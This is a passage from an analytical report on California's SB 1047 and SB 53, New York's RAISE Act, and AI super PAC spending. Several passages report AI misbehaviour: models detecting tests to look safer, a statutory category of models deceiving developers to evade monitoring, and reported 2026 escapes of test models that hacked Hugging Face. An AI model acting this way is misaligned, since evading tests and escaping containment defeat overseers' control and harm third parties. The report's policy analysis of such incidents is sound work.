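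The report also notes that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, an advantage Newsom did not mention. Test results are available only once a model exists, and user numbers only after release, so neither could have triggered the security measures and shutdown capability that SB 1047 required before training. The bill also let a state agency revise the compute threshold every year. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations, so he evidently did not think compute's weaknesses as a measure ruled out every law based on it.

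Newsom's second complaint was that SB 1047 did not take into account whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He was right in one sense, because a developer would have had to assess a covered model even if it planned to sell the model only for summarising emails.

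Wiener's statement did not answer this point separately, but the Assembly committee had addressed a version of it in June. The committee said the bill required basic risk assessments and prohibited a model's use only where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage. A test based on use also fits these harms badly, because someone seeking help with a pathogen can ask the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use for recipes. Newsom's criteria suit discrimination in hiring or lending much better, and they resemble the approach of Colorado's act.

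Newsom's third argument was that rules should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and should be able to keep pace with the technology. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, given the researchers who had helped to write it. He relied on the researchers' authority more than on data. The bill's design was a better defence, because developers chose their own tests and safeguards and had to review them every year. Anthropic had recommended this kind of regulation for a field whose methods were changing quickly.

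Evidence of danger grew soon after the veto. Anthropic had predicted in August 2024 that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. By May Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that they were needed against chemical, biological or nuclear weapons risks. Bommasani and colleagues cite both assessments, along with a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test. These company evaluations and expert tests do not show that anyone had used a model to cause a catastrophe, but they weaken the case for delay, since SB 1047 would have required the most advanced laboratories to run such assessments and keep records of them.

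Newsom and the bill's congressional critics had a stronger case about the quality of the tests. The expert report describes evaluation methods as ad hoc and notes that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could make them look safer than they are. An auditor in 2026 would have had few settled standards to apply. Whether this justified a veto depends on how standards develop. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted the science to come before the legal duty, while Anthropic expected the duty to push companies to invest in the science.

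Newsom sided with Wiener against OpenAI on the role of the states. He wrote that he disagreed with those who thought California had no part in regulating national security risks from AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. Events since have strengthened this argument. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, on which OpenAI's letter had relied heavily, and Congress has still passed no general AI law.

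In his veto message, Newsom did not make clear what version of SB 1047 he would have signed. KQED reports that he avoided taking a position when asked about the bill in May, and Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while the bill could still be amended. The session was over by late September, so supporters had to start again with a new bill in 2025.

### The expert report of June 2025

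Newsom asked three academics and policy leaders to recommend an approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. They released a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published the final version on 17 June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

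The report's guiding principle is "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so the state should require them to publish information and make it possible for others to check it. The report found that current disclosure was poor. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 47 per cent for transparency about risks and 31 per cent for transparency about the measures taken to reduce them. The report recommends more disclosure about training data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and how people use the models afterwards.

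The report relies on outside researchers for verification. Many companies' terms of service allow them to ban users who probe a model for dangerous flaws, so the report proposes legal protection for good-faith safety research. It suggests that whistleblower rules might cover conduct that breaks a company's own safety policy but not the law. It also recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and would start with a narrow list of harms.

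Bommasani and colleagues also argue that lawmakers can act before harm occurs. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also count models, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence. They cite tobacco and oil companies as firms that had information about risks that the public lacked, but add that AI companies may not behave the same way. This is a broader standard of evidence than the one Newsom appeared to apply in his veto.

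But the report does not recommend a general duty of reasonable care, a required shutdown capability or a ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risks. It acknowledges that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability. Anthropic had similarly warned in its letter on SB 1047 that, under disclosure rules alone, a company could publish a very weak safety plan and risk only public disapproval.

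Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the report, and according to his office it enacted the working group's recommendations. The bill kept SB 1047's published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the annual audits. It therefore followed the report more closely on transparency than on outside verification.

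## California's SB 53 of 2025

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but it does not set a level of safety that the plan must reach.

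### Who the act covers

The act (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that started below it. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

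SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only some of the harms that reach its thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A hacker who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid probably falls outside the definition, because a human is overseeing the model. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in similar form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

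### The safety framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

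The company describes its own approach to each subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing two days before the session's final vote, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Developers have wide discretion, though an empty document would probably not comply, since the act defines a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks.

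Suppose one company promises never to release a model that gives novices meaningful help in making a pathogen, and another promises only that its executives will review the test results before each release. Both frameworks could satisfy the act. If both companies release a model that gives such help, only the first has broken the law, as long as the second company's executives reviewed the results. The act therefore gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this incentive, because customers, journalists and researchers can compare them.

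### Reports to the public and the state

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer needs to give only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include this information in a system card, a technical document that many already publish with new models.

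Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The duty covers unreleased models, and the summaries are confidential.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

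- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

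SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe the kind of material they removed. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, and it could become evidence if the state sued.

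### Whistleblowers and fines

The act forbids retaliation against employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Employees can bring their own lawsuits, and the court can award legal fees to those who win. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

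SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training software and discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law would protect a report that the company had violated SB 53, but it may not help an engineer whose employer has broken no rule. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Contractors also lost protection, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer still lists them.

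A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek these fines. The state can seek a fine even if no one was harmed, whereas the final version of SB 1047 allowed civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat. But the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that could owe it. The act sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, so one that concealed an incident would break the law without facing this penalty.

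### How the bill changed in 2025

When the Senate first passed SB 53, by 37 votes to 0, the bill mainly concerned whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. The Assembly added the transparency duties later, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). By then Newsom's expert group had published its report.

In July Wiener and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed on amendments that strengthened the bill in most respects. The amendments added the 24-hour report and lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. They also exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less, to spare start-ups.

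The most important addition was an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether a developer was following its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance. The attorney general would have received a summary. The audit would not have judged whether the protocol was strict enough, so even this version of SB 53 would have let developers choose their own level of safety.

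The committee based the audit on the expert report's principle of "trust but verify". It compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and argued that developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models. It acknowledged that AI auditing was a young field with few agreed standards, so it gave the auditing market four years to develop, expecting that a legal requirement would create demand for auditors.

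Legislators deleted the audit requirement before the larger round of amendments on 5 September, as the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The table compares the July version with the law.

| Provision | After the July amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
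| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Power to change which companies the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Cyberattacks in the risk definition | Model conducts or assists an attack | Model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
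| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summary to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle the risk of serious incidents |

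According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the changes to lobbying by the technology industry. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Even after the cuts, the bill placed far more duties on developers than the version the Senate had earlier passed unanimously.

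Without the audit, SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. It also leaves out the legal protection the expert report had proposed for outside researchers who test models in good faith. To find out whether a company is telling the truth, the state depends mainly on whistleblowers, what outsiders can work out from published documents, and any investigation the attorney general opens.

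SB 53 also left out SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its requirement for safeguards before training, and its rules for cloud providers.

### Companies' positions and the governor's signature

Anthropic cautiously approved of SB 1047 but fully supported SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the company welcomed disclosure rules in place of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also argued that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals.

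No other frontier developer appears on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. Most of the public opposition came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. OpenAI also opposed it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

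The three associations that wanted amendments argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, and the expert report had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. But the associations overstated the gap in the law's coverage, because a small company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents.

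They also complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error and had no right to correct it first. The fine depends on severity, so the maximum is not automatic. But the complaint about correction was fair. The July version had given companies 30 days to fix the least serious violations, and legislators dropped that grace period when they replaced the tiered penalties with a single cap.

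Newsom presented the law as a way to "both boost innovation and protect public safety" (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). In his signing statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes, he added that California could shape policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

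Like SB 1047, SB 53 uses a computing threshold and disregards where a model is used, both of which Newsom had criticised. But it demands much less of companies and makes them produce the kind of evidence he had asked for. The most likely explanation for his signature is that he had objected more to what SB 1047 required of companies than to which companies it covered.

### The law in 2026

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026. Constantin reports that two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The law did not require the companies to report any of these events, and the public learned of the OpenAI hack because OpenAI disclosed it.

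The state concluded that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definitions explain why, since the hack killed or injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. The clause on deceptive models comes closer to applying, but it requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

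The July 2025 version of the bill might have covered the incident. It made a loss of control reportable if it damaged property, including intangible property, so coverage would have depended on what the models did to Hugging Face's systems and data. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill's 72-hour reporting rule might also have applied. But the narrower definitions in the September 2025 version are enough to explain the gap, and the legislature could widen them without reviving the rest of SB 1047.

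On 21 August OpenAI asked California to do something similar, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models still in training or evaluation for serious incidents, such as conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential data. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to request changes to the law. The request was a real but modest shift for a company that had opposed the bill, because its proposed definition of a serious incident closely matches an incident that OpenAI had already made public.

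In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of violating it at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In a framework published in May, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

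OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and published the results, which included a "critical" rating for Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI calls that policy the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older policy does not assess loss of control, the danger illustrated by the July hack.

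The accusation looks plausible on the published facts. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and publish summaries of the assessments it makes under that framework. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own rules, and if it assigned them privately, it appears not to have published the summaries. Its best defence is probably that the older evaluations served the same purpose under another name, but that is hard to argue for loss of control. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

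The number of incidents that companies reported during 2026 is not yet public, because the state's open-records law does not apply to their incident reports and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of them until 2027. The open-records law also does not apply to companies' summaries of internal risk.

### Existing practice as law

SB 53 largely turned what leading companies were already doing into a legal requirement. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. According to the act's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore does little to make the most careful companies more careful.

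The case for the law is that developers can drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers shows how a missing assessment, which before 2026 would have embarrassed the company, could now lead to a lawsuit by the state. The dispute also shows a weakness in the law, because OpenAI kept its working safety policy separate from the document it wrote for regulators. Other developers could do the same and keep the legally binding document as vague as the act allows.

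Supporters also value the law as a source of information. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. The Carnegie Endowment returned to this argument in November 2026 with *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long study of how to carry out the law. The study describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave the public exposed by waiting. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that later laws can rest on better evidence.

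The Carnegie study describes SB 53 as a critical first step but identifies several gaps. California needs to expand its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to AI systems that could speed up their own development by automating AI research. Basic implementation questions also remain open, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

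According to the study, the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. That overstates what SB 53 does, since the act gives no agency a specific power to inspect a model or order an audit. The study is also not a detached assessment, because one of its writers, Cuéllar, co-led the expert group that proposed the approach and now works at Anthropic. Still, the gaps it lists match what went wrong in July.

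California has started to set up AI auditing. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two further laws, one creating a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors and the other a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to go further. The measures they were told to consider include mandatory independent verification and emergency shutdown, both of which were in the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

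## New York's RAISE Act

New York became the second state with a frontier AI law on 19 December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature had passed a stricter version in June, before California enacted SB 53. The June version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Hochul signed that version on condition that legislators later replace its text with one close to California's, which contains no such ban.

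### Three versions of the act

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state Assembly and a former computer engineer, introduced the bill in March 2025. Andrew Gounardes, also a Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores wrote in a memo that AI laboratories needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Legislators removed the third-party review and the employee protection before both chambers passed the bill on 12 June.

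The table compares three texts published by the New York State Senate: Bores's original bill, the bill as passed (*Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and the replacement agreed with Hochul (published 2026).

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
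| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Casualties that count as critical or catastrophic | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
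| Maximum fine | 5 per cent of computing costs, then 15 per cent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The ban on release was the biggest difference between the June bill and SB 53. Like the ban in SB 1047, it also covered most internal use of a model. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the company would have needed effective safeguards before selling the model or using it internally. MultiState says the ban applied when the developer judged the risk unreasonable, but under the bill's text it did not depend on the developer's judgment. Under the amended act, as in California, releasing the model is illegal only if the company's own safety framework prohibits it.

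The switch from spending to revenue also frees some powerful laboratories from the main duties. For example, the June bill would have applied in full to a laboratory that had spent $300 million on computing for frontier models and had almost no customers. Under the amended act, the same laboratory would have only the light duties that SB 53 places on smaller developers, with no fine for ignoring them.

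The June bill also had a clause on distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The clause covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, and its supporters had Chinese companies such as DeepSeek in mind. Even with the clause, a company that had cheaply copied one model would have escaped the bill, which applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. An unnamed source therefore overstated the loss when telling Lapowsky (2025), a journalist for the news site Transformer, that those who removed the clause "just let China off the hook."

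Bores told MultiState that New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the deleted whistleblower section. If he is right, New York and California differ less on whistleblower protection than their frontier laws suggest.

All three versions include the 72-hour reporting deadline, but the amended act applies it to fewer events. The June bill required a report when a model acted on its own, or when someone stole its weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's definition, under which most incidents count only after someone has been hurt.

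The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models shows how much this matters. The June bill would have been in force by then, and OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack, although it could have argued that unreleased models were not operating in New York. Under the amended definition, New York would probably have concluded, as California did, that the company had no duty to report.

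The maximum fines for the largest companies fell at each stage. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training frontier models, the maximum for a first violation went from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million. The June bill also let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation. The amended act provides only for fines, though other state laws may give the attorney general that power.

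Some of the changes extended the law by lowering the casualty threshold, letting members of the public report incidents, and requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* also found that SB 53 specified the contents of a safety plan in more detail than the June bill did. Hochul's rewrite added that detail to New York's law.

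### How a governor can rewrite a bill

Hochul made these changes through chapter amendments, which let a New York governor renegotiate a bill after the legislature has passed it. By custom, legislators do not send a bill to the governor until she asks for it, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, so she can leave a controversial bill until December, when the legislature is out of session. The RAISE Act reached her on 9 December, almost six months after it passed, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025).

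The governor then proposes changes to the sponsors and legislative leaders, who know that she may veto the bill if they refuse. If they agree, she signs the original bill and issues a memo listing the changes. In the next session, both chambers vote on a second bill that would put the changes into law. No rule requires them to pass it, but according to MultiState, no legislature has gone back on such a deal.

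Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate, and had vetoed about one in eight. A governor has most of the bargaining power in negotiations over amendments. Bragg and Mellins reported that Democrats had for three sessions held enough seats to override a veto but had never done so. Overriding a veto is even harder when the bill reaches the governor in December, since legislators would have to return to Albany to vote.

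Sponsors usually prefer an amended law to none. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, a senator who later co-sponsored the RAISE Act, told Bragg and Mellins that legislators could return to the deleted parts in a later year. Advocates were less hopeful, because it is hard to build enthusiasm for those parts after the press has reported the new law.

Newsom had to accept or reject California's SB 1047 as the legislature had written it, and his veto set its supporters back a year. In New York, Hochul could remove the provisions she disliked and still sign the bill. This partly explains why New York was one of the few states with a safety law at the end of 2025, and why its law requires much less than the bill legislators passed.

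The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. She signed the amendments on 27 March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On a literal reading, the ban on releasing dangerous models was therefore law in New York for about a week, until the amendments repealed it and moved the act's start date to 2027.

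### The negotiations

Technology companies had lobbied hard before the June vote, according to City & State New York's *Albany Agenda* (2025). After the bill passed, NetChoice, a trade association, asked Hochul to veto it. NetChoice argued in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules, punish developers for what criminals did with their tools, and compel speech. AI companies and start-ups instead urged major changes and suggested that the bill follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

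Hochul's opening proposal gave the second group nearly everything it could have wanted. On 9 December she replaced the bill's entire text with SB 53, almost word for word. One of Lapowsky's sources described her message as "Take it or leave it." The sources also said she went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, which had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. The sources are unnamed, and some of them plainly disliked the proposal, but two news outlets reported the same rewrite and the final text is consistent with it.

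Industry lobbyists argued that matching laws would give companies certainty. Hochul made a similar argument when she signed the act, saying it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)). Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step towards clearer expectations for companies that operate in several states.

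The case for uniform rules justifies only some of the cuts to the RAISE Act. Uniform paperwork is useful because a company that must describe its safety tests under two sets of headings, with two sets of deadlines, spends money without making anyone safer. But a company writes the same document whether the fine for leaving it out is $1 million or $10 million. A ban on releasing dangerous models in New York would not have conflicted with SB 53 either, because a company could have obeyed both.

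Lapowsky also argues that a New York law with the same text as SB 53 would mainly have given a second attorney general the power to sue. SB 53 regulates how a developer behaves, and the largest developers already had to follow it. Privacy laws are different because each state that copies one gives rights to people who didn't have them.

Hochul gave a different reason in her approval message, writing that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This was a fair criticism of the safety plan, which the June bill described only in general terms, and of the release ban, which set no standard for telling a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one. It does not explain the lower fines, or the change from a threshold based on computing costs to one based on revenue,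 since the old threshold was just as specific.

The sponsors won some concessions over the next ten days. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour reporting deadline, in place of California's 15 days, and the rule that it runs from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The sponsors' own account, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), also lists higher fines for repeat violations, wider access to incident reports, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on the developers.

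They also won changes in wording. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, whereas a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. Gluck doubts that the change of verb will matter much in practice.

The new office is probably the sponsors' most important gain. It can adopt rules to carry out the act and consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks or information about what they did after an incident. It could use this power to strengthen the act's transparency rules without another vote in the legislature. California's law gives no agency comparable power. The office almost certainly could not bring back the ban on release, because nothing in the act authorises it to keep a model off the market for being unsafe. It can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for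 failing to file a statement of its ownership and contacts.

Gounardes called the amended act "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Both claims are defensible, since the act has a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat offenders and a regulator that can write rules. But it is only slightly stronger than California's law, and both men had voted in June for a much stronger version.

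### The campaign against Alex Bores

While negotiating with Hochul, Bores was also running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice choose Nadler's successor.

Leading the Future, the super PAC that had endorsed Florida's House speaker, made Bores its main target. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. The group's backers launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The group says it supports regulation of AI but wants Congress to take the lead.

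A rival network called Public First defended Bores. Brad Carson, the former congressman who had warned of "choke points" in state politics, helps to lead it. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm, but Carson told Newsday (2026) that it had already raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million of his own money.

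Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, but his defenders spent far more. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Public First spent roughly $13 million, while Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the groups that favour AI safety rules.

Bores still lost, with about 35 per cent of the vote to 39 per cent for Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Hochul and Nadler endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Lasher was also the favourite, so the result is hard to attribute to the AI industry's money.

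The result did not give the industry an ally either. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*, the official record of the RAISE Act, lists Lasher first among the bill's co-sponsors. On election night, he told supporters that he would not take his cues from either AI company. Carson had said "We win either way" before the vote, calling Lasher "very good on AI issues too."

### What the money can and cannot explain

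Most of this spending came after Hochul signed the act, so it cannot have caused the cuts. Legislators removed the audits and whistleblower protections before 12 June 2025, two months before Leading the Future was formed.

The threat of spending might have affected Hochul's rewrite. Leading the Future began advertising against Bores the same week Hochul sent back the bill, more than six months before the primary. One of Lapowsky's sources, who opposed the rewrite, guessed that "the super PAC scared her." Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, so she had political reasons to please both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations did not affect her decisions.

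Ordinary lobbying is more likely to have influenced the text, because companies were asking for the change that Hochul proposed. It involved much less money than the primary did. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 to oppose AI regulation in New York. The sponsors say their opponents spent millions.

### Spending across the country

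The Bores race took a large share of the money that AI groups spent on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 per cent) on supporting or opposing Bores. Sledge (2026) tracked this spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures.

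The two sides had spent fairly similar amounts by late June, with groups favouring lighter regulation spending $22 million and groups favouring safety rules nearly $28 million, according to Rogelberg. Leading the Future had the larger reserves. It and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

Both networks mostly backed winners in the primaries. By CNBC's count in the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Public First's non-profit arm had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These records are weak evidence of influence. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the industry group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI groups usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win.

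Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It had spent $7.4 million by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash across its network. Including the primaries, the two networks had spent at least $58 million, not counting Public First's general election spending. Only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

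Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, because so little AI money went to close races.

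### Whether it deters other legislators

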